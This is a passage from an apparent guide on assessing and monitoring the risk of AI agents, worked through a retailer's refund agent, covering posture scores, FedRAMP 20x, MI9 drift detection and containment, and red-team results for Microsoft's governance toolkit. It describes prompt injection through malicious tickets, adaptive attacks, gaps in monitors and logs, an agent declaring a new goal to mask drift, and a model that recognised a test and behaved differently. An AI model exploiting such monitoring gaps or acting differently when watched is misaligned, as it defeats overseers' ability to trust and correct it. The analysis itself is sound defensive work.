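The constant τ controls how quickly the score rises. If it is 2, one path gives 0.39, two give 0.63 and three give 0.78. At least two paths lead to the retailer's money, one through a malicious ticket and one through the script's server, so the base score would be 0.63. Taking the higher number instead of adding the two avoids counting the same weakness twice, since a bad setting is often part of an attack path. The third number, B<sub>min</sub>, gives assets with no findings a small minimum score, because a lack of findings doesn't prove that an asset is safe.

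The method then adjusts the base score for context. It considers how unusual the asset's settings are, how much else an attacker could reach from it, how important it is to the business and how sensitive its data is. Each factor v<sub>i</sub> ranges from 0 to 1, and with k factors available the context index is

1 − ∏(1 − v<sub>i</sub>)<sup>1/k</sup>

The published formulas have a flaw. The business factor uses the same kind of calculation, and every asset in live use scores 1.0 for its environment. A single 1.0 makes the product zero, which gives the business factor, and therefore the whole context index, its maximum value. A live server that displays the staff lunch menu would get the same context index as the payment account. Working software would have to keep these scores slightly below 1.

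Engelberg and colleagues tested the method on 131,625 resources from one company's live environment. When they changed or removed parts of the calculation, the scores responded as intended. This is a useful check for design mistakes, but it doesn't show that the top-ranked assets are the ones that most need attention.

#### Measuring performance

The scores above mostly describe what could go wrong. Khan, Joyce and Habiba (2025), in *AGENTSAFE*, propose measuring how well controls perform under attack. The three authors, who work at IBM, would run 50 to 100 test scenarios against an agent and record results such as:

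- the share of prompt injections that the controls block;
- the share of attempts to steal data that the monitoring system detects;
- how often the agent acts on information its model has made up;
- how often an attempt to pause or stop the agent succeeds.

Test results are easier to interpret than a posture score. If the refund agent's controls blocked 45 of 50 malicious tickets, the retailer would know that roughly one in ten got through, at least for attacks like those tested. It could then decide whether the $200 limit made that tolerable.

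The proposal also combines the results into a single Risk Coverage Score, weighted by the severity and likelihood of each risk, but does not specify the formula. The formula will have to reverse the scale of some results, because a higher rate is better for blocked attacks but worse for acting on invented facts.

Small test sets also limit what a company can promise. In one of Khan and colleagues' examples, a hospital requires its software to stop an unauthorised request for patient records within 200 milliseconds at least 99.9% of the time. To support that figure with 95% confidence, the hospital would need about 3,000 attempts without a failure. A hundred successful attempts would support a claim of only about 97%. The paper sets out a plan for testing but reports no results.

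### Where the weights come from

All of these methods use weights that somebody chose, including the methods that appear to have none. The toolkit weights its components equally, which implies that a missing logging component is as serious as a missing defence against prompt injection.

| Method | Who decides what counts most | What its designers tested |
|---|---|---|
| TAIP | Managers at the company that uses it | A calculation for a fictitious firm |
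| AIVSS in AAGATE | The designers of the scoring formula and the platform's decision tree | Two illustrative events |
| Asset score | Its developers, who assigned a number to each label | How the scores respond to changes |
| AGENTSAFE | Whoever judges the severity and likelihood of each risk | Nothing yet |

Lupo and colleagues want the weights and thresholds to reflect a company's "risk appetite", or how much risk its managers are willing to accept. This leaves the decision to the people responsible for the consequences. But two companies with identical agents and evidence can then get different colour ratings, so customers and regulators can't compare them without seeing the weights. A manager under pressure could also lower a threshold until the agent was rated green.

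To validate a set of weights properly, researchers would have to show that failures with higher weights lead to more or larger losses. None of the tests in the table does this. Whether posture scores predict incidents at all is a separate question.

In the meantime, a company can at least check how much its conclusions depend on the weights. The refund agent scores 62.5% if least privilege has a weight of 2, but only 36% if the weight is 8. A rule that approves agents above 60% would therefore accept or reject this agent based on a weight that reasonable assessors could dispute. The order of repairs is more stable, because the only other control that hasn't passed is the email restriction, which has a weight of 1. The key comes first as long as least privilege has a weight above 1.

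### Reporting unknown results

An assessment tool often can't reach a finding on most of a company's controls. The *Assessment Engine Coverage Matrix*, published in May 2026 with an agent governance framework for financial firms, is unusually open about this. The framework has 78 controls, mostly for agents built with Microsoft's products:

| How the tool handles the control | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
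| Checks at least part of it automatically | 7 | 9% |
| Leaves it to a human reviewer | 38 | 49% |
| Has no working test yet and reports "unknown" | 33 | 42% |

If a bank passed all seven automatic controls and the tool left out the other 71, the bank would score 100%. If the tool counted those 71 as failures, the bank would score 9%. Both scores are misleading, because no one has checked whether the bank passes those 71 controls. Even if a reviewer settled all 38 manual controls, the bank would have findings on only 58% of the list.

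Six of the seven automatic controls also include at least one check that the tool can't perform. For example, one control requires a sign-in method that resists phishing, but the tool can only check that a policy requires multifactor authentication, not whether the method resists phishing. For two other controls, it can confirm that a company has turned on its audit log or has a data retention policy, but not whether the logging plan or retention period is adequate. A pass on any of these controls may mean only that a setting exists.

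Some unknowns come from simple mistakes. The matrix lists two tests that exist in the software but that no control uses. According to the matrix, this usually happens because the names no longer match. If a tool left unknowns out of a company's score, a mismatch like this could raise the score.

The formulas for combining findings often cannot represent an unknown. TAIP accepts only success or failure as evidence, and the toolkit's basic mode marks a component as either present or missing. In the asset score, Engelberg and colleagues give a database 0.0 for data type if it clearly holds data of unknown sensitivity, but 0.25 if the data is known to be low-sensitivity. A company could therefore lower a database's priority by not finding out how sensitive its data is.

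How best to treat an unknown depends on the decision. Before giving an agent access to money, the retailer should treat an unknown on an important control as a failure, because nobody has shown that the control works. In a monthly report, the retailer should list unknowns separately and explain why each is unknown, since a control that needs a human reviewer calls for a different response from one that has no test.

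For the refund agent, the report could look like this:

| Finding | Share by weight | Controls | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 50% | Ownership, refund approval, logging | Repeat the tests next month |
| Fail | 40% | Least privilege | Replace the shared key with separate, narrower ones |
| Unknown | 10% | Email restriction | Submit test tickets that ask the agent to write to another address |

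The email test will leave the score at 50% or raise it to 60%. The retailer doesn't need to wait for the result before replacing the key.

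## Keeping the assessment current

The refund agent's report describes the agent on the day of the tests. Vendors often promise "continuous" assessment instead, but that word can refer to three different speeds:

- how often evidence arrives;
- how often someone tests a control against that evidence;
- how quickly a new result changes the finding that managers see.

Suppose the payment service sends the retailer its list of refunds once a day. Software compares the list with the gateway's approvals once a week, and the dashboard imports the result overnight. An unapproved $900 refund could then go unnoticed for up to nine days: one waiting for the list, seven for the comparison and one for the dashboard. If the dashboard refreshed every minute, it would reload the same result until the next weekly comparison.

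The dashboards in dshapi's *Orbyx AI SPM*, an open-source posture management project, refresh every 30 seconds, but the system saves risk scores only every five minutes, so ten refreshes in a row can display the same score. A five-minute delay rarely matters, but a dashboard would look just as up to date if the last test had been a month ago.

FedRAMP, the US programme that certifies cloud services for federal agencies, now avoids the word "continuous" in its requirements. It uses "persistently" for work that repeats in frequent cycles but may have gaps, and its definition of that word mentions the "historical misuse" of "continuous" in federal security policies (FedRAMP, 2026).

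### When a finding stops being valid

Consider the retailer's approval rule over one month:

| Day | Event | Finding on the dashboard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An engineer tests policy version 12, and the gateway holds a $201 refund | Pass |
| 12 | The retailer switches to version 13, which exempts members of its loyalty scheme | Pass |
| 30 | A manager reads the assessment | Pass |

Nobody tested version 13, so no test supported the pass for 18 days. The new version might work as the retailer intended, so the correct finding from day 12 is "unknown", not "fail". Weekly tests on days 1, 8 and 15 would have shortened the gap to three days, and a test triggered by the change could have shortened it to minutes.

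Policy changes aren't the only ones that can void a finding:

| What changes | Example | What to retest |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The supplier moves the agent to a newer language model | Resistance to malicious tickets |
| Prompt | The support team tells the agent to be more generous about late deliveries | Whether customers can talk the agent into improper refunds |
| Tool | The refund tool gains a field for the destination account | Least privilege and refund approval |
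| Permission | An administrator lets the agent's account export customer data | Least privilege |
| Policy | Version 13 exempts loyalty members | Refund approval |
| Memory | The agent saves a note that one customer never has to send photos of damage | How the agent handles that customer's claims |
| Data source | The agent starts reading suppliers' web pages | Resistance to instructions hidden in those pages |

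A change voids only the findings that depend on what changed. The gateway applies the $200 rule without using the language model, so a new model doesn't void the test of that rule. But the retailer would have to repeat its tests with malicious tickets, because those results depend on how the model responds.

To automate this, the retailer could store the versions of everything the test relied on with each finding. When one of them changes, software would set the finding to "unknown" and start a new test. This event-driven retesting works only if the software detects the change, and an outside supplier might update its model without telling anyone. An agent that saves notes all day poses a different problem, because its memory changes too often for a full retest each time.

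Expiry dates cover these cases. If a pass is valid for seven days, it becomes "unknown" on the eighth unless someone repeats the test. A certification rule from FedRAMP (2026) sets a similar age limit by requiring a provider's application to show the state of its service as the provider verified it within the previous seven days.

### Choosing how often to test

NIST's Special Publication 800-137, its 2011 guide to continuous monitoring, treats monitoring as continuous if it is frequent enough to support decisions about risk, so even a quarterly check can qualify. It doesn't prescribe intervals, but tells organisations to consider how often a control changes, how much harm a failure could cause, whether the control has known weaknesses, and what they know about current threats. Their tolerance for risk and their reporting duties also matter.

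For the refund agent, a reasonable schedule might be:

| Control | Main consideration | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege for the payment key | Known weakness and a large possible loss | Daily until the retailer replaces the key, then weekly |
| Refund approval | Critical control, and the policy changes often | Daily and after each policy change |
| Resistance to malicious tickets | Attackers keep changing their methods | Weekly and after each change to the model or prompt |
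| Named owner | Rarely changes, and a gap does little immediate harm | Every three months |

The retailer can also choose how often to test based on the loss it could tolerate. If someone could take $5,000 a day without triggering any other alarm, the retailer could lose about $35,000 between weekly tests, plus whatever the thief took before someone acted on the result. Comparing two lists every day is probably worthwhile to reduce that loss, but testing the agent with hundreds of new malicious tickets each day might not be, especially if a person has to judge the answers.

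### FedRAMP 20x

FedRAMP is moving from periodic documents to repeated tests. Under its older route, Rev5, providers show they are secure mainly by documenting their plans. FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026) requires an independent assessment every year, but many Rev5 controls need to be included only once every three years. The latest independent finding on one of those controls could therefore be almost three years old.

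The newer route, 20x, is built around Key Security Indicators, short statements of outcomes that a provider must keep demonstrating. For example, FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026) requires providers to manage their systems' configuration with automation and persistently review it for drift. Another indicator calls for automated testing of changes throughout deployment.

The pilot rules, in FedRAMP's *Persistent Validation and Assessment*, show how this works:

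1. Software tested the indicators for computer systems at least every seven days or every three, depending on the level of certification.
2. Providers checked the indicators for people and procedures at least every three months.
3. If a check failed, the provider had to treat the problem as a vulnerability and deal with it. A breakdown in the checking process also counted as a vulnerability.
4. An independent assessor examined whether the checks were accurate and covered the whole service. The assessor couldn't rely on screenshots or other static output, except to judge the process that produced them.

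The rule about breakdowns is especially useful because a scanner that has stopped running reports no failures. A company that looks only for failures could then assume its system is secure when the scanner is broken.

The pilots have since ended, and 20x is now a regular route to certification. According to FedRAMP (2026), the second pilot received 14 qualifying submissions. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives most of the dates for the next stage:

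| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 4 July 2026 | The new rules took effect for new 20x certifications |
| 7 December 2026 | Deadline for adopting the new vulnerability rules |
| 1 January 2027 | The rules apply to existing certifications and new Rev5 certifications |
| 11 June 2027 | FedRAMP stops accepting new Rev5 certifications |

The December deadline comes from a separate notice by FedRAMP (2026). The final version of those rules, FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026), keeps the three-month check on people and procedures and adds a rule on persistent drift detection. FedRAMP also cut the number of indicators from 60 to 46, according to its *Changelog* (2026). This simplified the programme less than it seems, because ten of the indicators became ordinary rules and providers must follow more than 150 rules in addition to the indicators.

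20x makes some evidence machine-readable and much more recent, but people still do much of the work. Providers send agencies a report every three months, and an independent assessor examines every 20x indicator at least once a year for most classes of certification. FedRAMP also excludes generative AI output from "deterministic telemetry", its term for verifiable data taken directly from a system, so a language model's summary of a firewall's settings can't replace the settings themselves.

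The rules also link changes to new assessments. Davis Wright Tremaine describes three types of significant change:

- **Routine recurring changes**, such as regular repairs, require no notice.
- **Adaptive changes** don't recur routinely but introduce no substantial risk that needs an in-depth assessment. Providers report them within 10 business days of finishing.
- **Transformative changes** could alter earlier judgments about risk. Providers give notice 30 and 10 business days before they start, and again after they finish and validate the change.

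The retailer doesn't have to follow these rules, but it could borrow the categories. Giving the refund agent a payout tool would clearly be transformative. A new version of its language model is harder to classify. A supplier might call the update routine, even though it could change how the agent responds to every malicious ticket.

### Detecting drift in behaviour

FedRAMP's examples of drift include changes to settings, software, privileges and running processes. An agent can also start behaving differently when none of these has changed, perhaps because customers have learned which stories get them refunds. *MI9* (Wang, Singhal and colleagues, 2025), by a team at Barclays, proposes a way to detect such changes. MI9 is a framework that a company adds to its existing agents.

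MI9 collects three types of event. Cognitive events include setting a goal or reading from memory. Action events include calling a tool, and coordination events include passing work to another agent or asking a person for help. A gateway like the retailer's mostly records actions, whereas MI9 could also detect that an agent had changed its goal before it called a tool. However, some agent software exposes little besides actions, so MI9 would get few cognitive or coordination events from it.

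#### A baseline for each goal

MI9 builds a separate baseline for each goal, recording how often the agent uses each tool and the order in which events occur. The agent uses different tools for a damaged coat than for a question about delivery, so a single baseline might raise an alarm whenever the mix of tickets changed.

It then measures how far recent behaviour has moved from the baseline, using Jensen-Shannon divergence:

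D = ½ Σ p<sub>i</sub> log<sub>2</sub>(p<sub>i</sub> / m<sub>i</sub>) + ½ Σ q<sub>i</sub> log<sub>2</sub>(q<sub>i</sub> / m<sub>i</sub>)

Here p<sub>i</sub> is a tool's share of calls in the baseline, q<sub>i</sub> is its recent share, and m<sub>i</sub> is the average of the two. The result is 0 if the patterns are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. Suppose the refund agent's calls for damaged goods change like this:

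| Tool | Baseline | This week |
|---|---|---|
| Read a ticket | 40% | 40% |
| Look up a customer | 30% | 10% |
| Issue a refund | 10% | 30% |
| Send an email | 20% | 20% |

The divergence is only about 0.08, but the agent may now be paying people without looking them up. MI9 sets its alarm threshold according to how much the agent's behaviour has varied in the past, so 0.08 could trigger an alarm for a steady agent but not for an erratic one. For measurements such as response time, it instead uses the Mann-Whitney U test to check whether recent values differ from the baseline.

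An agent could try to explain away strange behaviour by declaring a new goal. MI9 adopts a new baseline only if the agent's behaviour and outside information support the change. Slow drift could be harder to catch, because a threshold that adapts to past variation might widen as the agent's behaviour gets worse.

#### Graduated containment

MI9 treats drift as a warning, not as proof of a violation. Depending on the agent's risk level and the other warning signs, it can respond in four ways:

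1. **Monitoring:** the agent keeps working, but MI9 collects more data and asks a person to check high-risk decisions.
2. **Planning intervention:** the agent finishes its current task but can't start new plans until someone has reviewed it.
3. **Tool restriction:** the agent loses some tools or can use them only to read information.
4. **Isolation:** the agent works with simulated tools that give realistic replies but have no effect.

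Wang and colleagues prefer these steps to an immediate shutdown because stopping an agent halfway through a task can itself cause damage. For instance, a trading agent might leave a bank exposed to a loss. The refund agent could safely lose its refund tool and still sort tickets for human staff.

#### The results

The team compared MI9 with two combinations of existing tools on 1,033 synthetic scenarios, 362 of which contained no attack. Both combinations used Open Policy Agent to make decisions. One got its data from OpenTelemetry and the other from LangSmith, a service for tracing what agents do.

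| Result | MI9 | OpenTelemetry | LangSmith |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations detected | 99.8% | 94.0% | 68.5% |
| Violations with an early warning | 67% | 34% | 11% |
| Attempted violations blocked | 58% | 12% | 2% |

The last row matters most when an action is hard to reverse. MI9 detected almost every violation but failed to block about two in five, so a retailer that relied on it might often learn about a bad refund only after paying it.

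The experiment is weak evidence that MI9 would work on real agents. Versions of Google's Gemini model wrote the scenarios, generated the monitoring logs and judged the results. The figures may reflect how a language model expects MI9 to perform, not how well its statistics would work on messy data. The alternatives also received no cognitive events, where the team says most violations began.

The paper doesn't score drift detection separately or list gradual drift among its attack types. Its reported false positive rate of about 0.01% is a share of MI9's detections, not of normal activity, so it doesn't show how often MI9 would interrupt an agent that was behaving well.

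Synthetic tests are still useful for checking whether a detector recognises attacks that are too rare to wait for, but they can't show how many false alarms a holiday sale would cause. To find out, the retailer could run the detector on live traffic for a few weeks without letting it block anything, and add some fake tickets that should set it off. Wang and colleagues also say that MI9 needs testing in live systems.

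### From a finding to a fix

Finding a problem sooner helps only if someone fixes it. The refund agent's owner, the head of customer support, can't replace its overpowered payment key, so the retailer should assign the least privilege failure to someone who can. The repair might go like this:

| Day | Action | State of the problem |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The retailer assigns the finding to a payments engineer, with a deadline of day 4 | Open |
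| 1 | The engineer asks the payment service to cap daily payouts | Partially mitigated |
| 3 | The engineer gives the agent and the script separate, narrower keys | Partially mitigated |
| 4 | An assessor tries a small payout to a test account with the old key, and it works | Partially mitigated |
| 4 | The engineer cancels the old key, and the assessor's next attempt fails | Remediated |

Without the retest, the retailer might have closed the finding on day 3, when the new keys were working but a thief could still have used the old one. The assessor should also check that ordinary refunds still go through. Because the repair changed the agent's permissions, the assessor also needs to retest any other finding that relied on the old key.

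The labels in the last column follow FedRAMP's definitions. A vulnerability is remediated only when it is gone and tests no longer detect it. If a provider intends to fix a vulnerability but misses the deadline, it is overdue. If the provider doesn't intend to fix it fully, or leaves it overdue for too long, it becomes an accepted vulnerability. The provider has to list accepted vulnerabilities in its quarterly reports so agencies can see them.

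Deadlines should depend on how dangerous each weakness is. Anecdotes' *FedRAMP VDR & VER*, a page from a compliance software company, lists FedRAMP time limits ranging from 12 hours to 192 days. The shortest applies to high-impact weaknesses that attackers can reach from the internet and are likely to exploit. The retailer's key probably needs a deadline of days, while a missing owner's name could wait a few weeks.

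### When the score controls the agent

Some systems use a posture or risk score to decide what an agent may do next. Orbyx AI SPM allows requests with a risk score below 0.30, escalates those from 0.30 up to 0.70, and blocks the rest. In April 2026, the queue for sending escalated requests to a human reviewer was still on the project's list of features to build.

This approach lets a company respond to danger before an assessor has read the report. But each score changes what the agent does, and the next score is based on records of that activity.

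In Orbyx, repeated suspicious signals raise a session's score, and a separate scanner looks for sessions with several blocked requests. Suppose the retailer built a simpler system with the same thresholds, in which every denied call added 0.05 to the agent's score. The agent starts at 0.25 and keeps retrying a refund with a mistyped order number. Its score reaches 0.30 after one denial, when the gateway starts escalating its calls, and 0.70 after nine, when the gateway blocks them all. Each blocked call then counts as another denial, so the score keeps rising even after someone corrects the order number.

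MI9 could create a similar loop. If it removed the refund tool and the agent otherwise worked normally, the restriction alone would make the agent's tool use differ from the baseline by about 0.05, more than half the divergence in the earlier example. Unless MI9 adjusted the baseline, it might treat this difference as further drift.

The feedback can also make an agent look safer than it is. Suppose a high score causes the gateway to send every refund to Dana for approval. She rejects the bad ones, so the losses stop and the score falls. The gateway then removes the extra approvals, although the agent is just as easy to fool as before.

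The retailer can reduce these problems by recording the score and any active restrictions alongside each decision. It can then separate denials caused by the agent's requests from those caused by the score. It should also base part of the score on evidence unaffected by the restrictions, such as the payment key's permissions or tests on a separate copy of the agent with its normal tools. Before lifting a restriction, it should repeat the test that the agent failed.

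## Whether a clean record shows low risk

Suppose the retailer's assessor searches the month's gateway log and finds no violations, which are actions that policy forbids but that went ahead anyway. The 240 denied calls don't count, because the gateway stopped them. A manager who hears this may conclude that the refund agent is low risk. That conclusion relies on five premises:

1. The log contains every action.
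2. The assessor would recognise a violation in the log.
3. Policy forbids whatever would be harmful.
4. Future months will resemble the last one.
5. There is a limit to the harm that one action can do.

If any of these premises is false, the agent could be dangerous despite its clean record. Strong evidence for one premise can't make up for a lack of evidence for another.

### Whether the log contains every action

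The agent and the script together carried out about 12,500 calls. The gateway allowed 10,000 from the agent, and the other 2,500, from the script, bypassed it. The log doesn't cover the script's calls, which are a fifth of the total. Even if all the agent's calls complied, the true share of violations could be anywhere from 0% to 20%.

The missing calls may differ from the recorded ones because they all come from one program, which no gateway checks and whose key permits payouts to any account. The log is also less complete for payments than for calls in general. If one in ten of the agent's calls is a refund, the log covers about 1,000 uses of the payment key and misses 2,500, or 71% of the total.

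The retailer can check the script's payments on the payment service's list, but that list doesn't cover other actions. If a second script had a copy of the agent's password for the customer database, the retailer would need the database's log too.

Certified software doesn't solve this problem. Microsoft's *AGT Conformance* describes tests for whether software follows the specifications of the company's Agent Governance Toolkit. To conform, the software must intercept every tool call before it runs, with no way to bypass the check. But the tests examine only the governance software, so they can't find a forgotten script on one of the retailer's servers.

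### How much a month without violations rules out

The gateway can allow a call that breaks the retailer's rules. For example, the rules may forbid refunds for undamaged goods, but the gateway checks only the amount. To find such violations, the assessor needs a detector, which could be software or a person who reads the log.

Suppose first that the detector never misses a violation. Let *p* be the chance that any one allowed call is a violation, and suppose the calls are independent, so that one violation doesn't make another more likely. The chance of finding no violations in *n* calls is then

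(1 − p)<sup>n</sup>

To find the highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean month, the assessor sets this chance to 5% and solves for *p*:

(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p* when *p* is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. For 10,000 calls, it gives an upper bound of 3/10,000, or 0.03% per call. If the true rate were higher, fewer than one month in 20 would show no violations. The true rate may well be zero, but the log can't rule out an average of three violations a month.

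Real detectors miss things. The share of violations that a detector catches is its recall, *r*. The assessor sees a violation only if one occurs and the detector catches it, which has a probability of *r* × *p* per call. The upper bound is therefore 3/(r × n):

| Recall | Upper bound per call | Upper bound per month |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.03% | 3 |
| 60% | 0.05% | 5 |
| 30% | 0.1% | 10 |
| 10% | 0.3% | 30 |
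| 0% | None | None |

The bottom row describes a log that nobody has checked. It also contains no known violations.

To estimate recall, the assessor could add 50 known violations to a copy of the log and count how many the detector finds. If it finds 30, the estimate is 60%, but with so few tests the true recall could plausibly be from about 45% to 74%. At 45%, the bound rises to almost seven violations a month. The 60% may also be an average of very different rates for different kinds of violation. A detector might catch every refund with a missing photo but miss every refund split into several small ones. Its recall for split refunds would then be zero, so a clean log would put no upper bound on how many occurred.

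Attempts to reduce false alarms can lower recall. *How Agents Fail*, a LessWrong post about testing agents, reports that its author's first detector had a 93% false positive rate. It raised an alarm when an agent merely read a file containing secrets, which the author expected the agent to do. The author then limited the check to what the agent wrote and the output of its commands. The change was sensible, but a narrower check can also miss real violations, so an assessor should measure recall again after each change.

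#### Shared models and prompts

The independence assumption is often the weakest part of this calculation. Suppose the retailer runs ten copies of the refund agent, and each makes 10,000 calls without a violation. With 100,000 clean calls, the rule of three gives a bound of 0.003%. But all ten copies use the same language model and the same prompt, so a story that fools one will probably fool the others, and the extra calls partly repeat the same test.

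The problem is worse when one event affects every call. Suppose the supplier updates the model once a month, and a bad update would make all the agents careless about refunds. What matters then is the number of updates the retailer has been through. The approximation 3/n is poor for small numbers, so the assessor should use the exact formula:

p = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/n</sup>

After 12 updates without trouble, the upper bound on the chance that the next one causes trouble is 22%. After only one such update, the bound is 95%, no matter how many calls the agents made that month.

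The rule of three is still useful for failures that occur independently, such as an agent misreading the occasional order number. The retailer would probably learn more about the agent by testing it on a hundred different kinds of refund request than on another 10,000 ordinary ones.

### Whether policy forbids what is harmful

Even a complete log and a perfect detector would reveal only actions that break a rule. Microsoft describes how a developer could add its toolkit to an agent but forget to load any policy files. The toolkit then allows everything by default, although its dashboard can still show the agent as "governed". The agent would have a clean record because it had no rules to break. Companies can prevent this with a strict mode that denies any action not explicitly allowed by a rule.

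A policy with many sensible rules can also permit harmful combinations of actions, as with the agent that is allowed to read a customer list and post to a public channel. The refund agent could look up one customer and email that person's address to another customer, and the log would show two allowed calls and no violation.

The harm can also involve more than one agent. Kaptein and colleagues describe a bank that must keep its advisers' confidential information from its traders. An advisory agent reads about a pending deal and delegates a task to a trading agent. Neither agent breaks its own rules, but together they may breach this separation. An assessor who reads the two logs separately could find both clean.

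The retailer can add rules for combinations it has thought of, such as one that stops an email containing another customer's details. This is worth doing, but Kaptein and colleagues warn that a new constraint can push an agent onto a path nobody anticipated. The retailer therefore also needs signs of harm that don't depend on its rules, such as customers' complaints, disputed payments and missing stock. If complaints double while the log stays clean, the policy probably has a gap.

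### The toolkit's red-team figures

Microsoft's *Agent Governance Toolkit*, the project's introductory page, reports a much-repeated result from red-team testing, in which testers play the part of attackers. The policy violation rate was 26.67% with safety instructions in the agent's prompt and 0.00% with the toolkit's enforcement. These rates measure how often agents broke rules, which is different from how often they caused harm.

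Microsoft ran the test internally with 60 prompts, 45 adversarial and 15 valid, matched to OWASP's list of risks for agents. In the version with a rate of 26.67%, only the model's adherence to its instructions could prevent the action the attacker wanted. Microsoft says this rate means that more than one in four adversarial scenarios succeeded, which suggests 12 out of 45, although 16 out of all 60 would give the same percentage.

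The same comparison appears in *Agent Control Plane*, a software package from Imran Siddique's code repository. Help Net Security's *Microsoft releases open-source toolkit to govern autonomous AI agents* quotes Siddique, an engineering manager at Microsoft, on the toolkit's design. The figures therefore seem to come from people who were developing this approach.

The test used only 45 attacks. If they were a random sample of possible attacks, the rate for prompts could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 42%. Zero successes in 45 would be consistent with a true rate of up to 6%, so the two decimal places in "0.00%" overstate the test's precision.

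Microsoft could fairly answer that enforcement isn't a matter of chance, because the model has no part in the verdict. This is an advantage over instructions in a prompt. But it also means that the 0.00% mostly follows from the design, since the toolkit will score zero on any attack that goes through it and that its rules already cover. It is harder to find out how many harmful actions the rules don't cover, and a count of violations doesn't measure that.

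Two refunds show how far apart violations and harm can be:

| Refund | Violation? | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| $180 to a customer who lied about a damaged coat | No | $180 |
| $210 to an honest customer, without the required approval | Yes | None |

A gateway that enforced the $200 rule perfectly would allow the first refund and block the second. Its violation rate would be 0%, but the retailer would still lose $180. Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* says that agents' failures are usually "bad outcomes" rather than "bad output", often because an agent has combined several tools.

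The valid prompts matter too, because a gateway that blocked every request would have no violations but would be useless. There are only fifteen valid prompts, so even if the toolkit allowed all of them, it could still be wrongly blocking up to 18% of valid requests.

Microsoft's other tests don't measure losses. The conformance suite checks, for instance, that the same request under the same policy always gets the same decision, and that an error leads to a denial. A policy that consistently allowed refunds to customers who lie would pass both checks. Microsoft's *Governance Overhead Benchmark* (2026) measures only speed. It finds that the full set of checks typically adds about 0.07 milliseconds to an action, which is good evidence that enforcement won't slow an agent down.

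A later copy of the introductory page, in Gitpedia's *Agent governance toolkit*, no longer includes the comparison and instead says that actions the toolkit denies are "structurally impossible". This claim is too strong for the retailer, whose script never goes through the gateway. The same page says that the policy engine and the agent share a process by default, and recommends running each agent in a separate container. Rubinlake's *Agent Governance Toolkit*, a consultancy's review, advises companies to assume that published red-team findings apply to them until they have checked the version they use.

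### Whether future months will resemble the last one

A clean month may mean that nobody attacked the agent. To learn how well the agent resists attacks, the retailer needs to know how many attacks it faced. If the agent faced 20 malicious tickets and resisted them all, the upper bound on its failure rate is 14%. If it faced none, there is no bound, even with 10,000 clean calls.

Attackers also learn which attacks work. If the retailer's controls block 45 of 50 test tickets and attackers discover the five that get through, they can send only those. The block rate then falls from 90% to zero, although the agent and its controls have not changed. The 90% rate applied only to that set of tickets, and attackers have no reason to send tickets in the same proportions.

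The copy of the toolkit's page on Gitpedia cites a study by Andriushchenko and colleagues in which adaptive attacks, which the researchers tailored to their targets, succeeded 100% of the time against several models, including GPT-4o. Microsoft's fixed set of prompts succeeded about a quarter of the time. The two tests used different attacks and measured different things, and GPT-4o is now an old model, so the gap doesn't measure the exact effect of adaptation. But a defence that stops most of a fixed list of prompts can do much worse against someone who keeps trying.

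The types of failure that testers look for also change. In April 2025, Microsoft's security testers published a list of the ways agents can fail, based largely on interviews, threat modelling and early experience. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* describes what they learned from another year of testing. A company that still used only its 2025 tests could keep getting good results on an outdated list.

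Sometimes the model can tell that it is being tested. In *How Agents Fail*, the model Sonnet 4.6 recognised the set-up as a security evaluation and wrote a review of the attempted attack instead of following its instructions. That might be good judgment, but a tester can't assume the model would be as careful with a real attack, because a real attacker would try to make the request look ordinary.

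Past records are a better guide to honest mistakes. An agent that misreads one order number in 5,000 will probably keep doing so at about the same rate, unless someone changes the model or the order form. Limits on the agent's permissions also carry over from month to month, since a more persuasive ticket can't change them. For defences that depend on the model's judgment, the retailer should have testers invent new attacks after seeing how the current defences work, and report the test date with the result.

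### How much one action can cost

With a detector that catches 60% of violations, the clean log was consistent with an average of five violations a month. If each is a wrong refund of at most $200, the retailer would lose an average of up to $1,000 a month, which it might accept.

Suppose the account that the agent uses to look up customers can also delete the customer database. If losing the database would cost $2 million and the chance of a deletion is one in 1,000 each month (both figures are invented), the expected loss is $2,000 a month, twice as much as the five refunds. A report that counts violations would show five for the refunds and, in nearly every month, zero for the database.

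A clean record can't show that such a rare event is unlikely enough. By the rule of three, the retailer would need about 3,000 months without a deletion to show that the monthly chance is below one in 1,000. That is 250 years, during which the agent would have to stay the same.

The manager could answer that the agent has never tried to delete anything and has no tool for doing so. This is some reassurance, but an agent's tools don't always limit what it can do. Microsoft's limitations page gives the example of an agent that receives an email password for one task and still has it during the next, which doesn't require email. An attacker who takes over the agent during the second task can use the password. The toolkit doesn't track which passwords an agent holds.

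To guard against very large losses, the retailer should rely on limits it can check directly. It could remove the agent's right to delete records, keep backups that the agent's account can't reach, and cap daily payouts at the payment service. If the service enforces a $5,000 cap, the assessor knows that payments can't cost more than $5,000 a day, which a clean log can't show.

### What a rise in denials means

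Managers often watch denied calls as well as violations. Suppose the gateway denies 240 calls in one month and 480 in the next. This could be bad news, good news or no news at all:

| Possible cause | What to check | What it suggests about risk |
|---|---|---|
| The agent handled twice as many tickets | Whether denials are still 2.3% of attempted calls | More exposure, but the same rate |
| More people are attacking the agent | The text of the tickets, and which customers sent them | A greater threat |
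| The retailer made a rule stricter | The rule and policy version for each denial | Lower risk, or more honest customers turned away |
| The agent keeps retrying calls that fail | The number of different requests behind the denials | Usually a fault in the software |
| A new model or prompt attempts more forbidden actions | The results when old and new versions handle the same tickets | A less reliable agent |
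| The retailer routed the script through the gateway | Which program made each denied call | Lower risk, because the gateway now checks more calls |

Several of these can happen at once, so the retailer should first group the denials by rule, program and request. If the 480 denials are 240 requests that the agent tried twice, an engineer needs to fix the retries. An agent that keeps retrying calls to a failing service can bring down other services that depend on it, according to Microsoft's post for developers.

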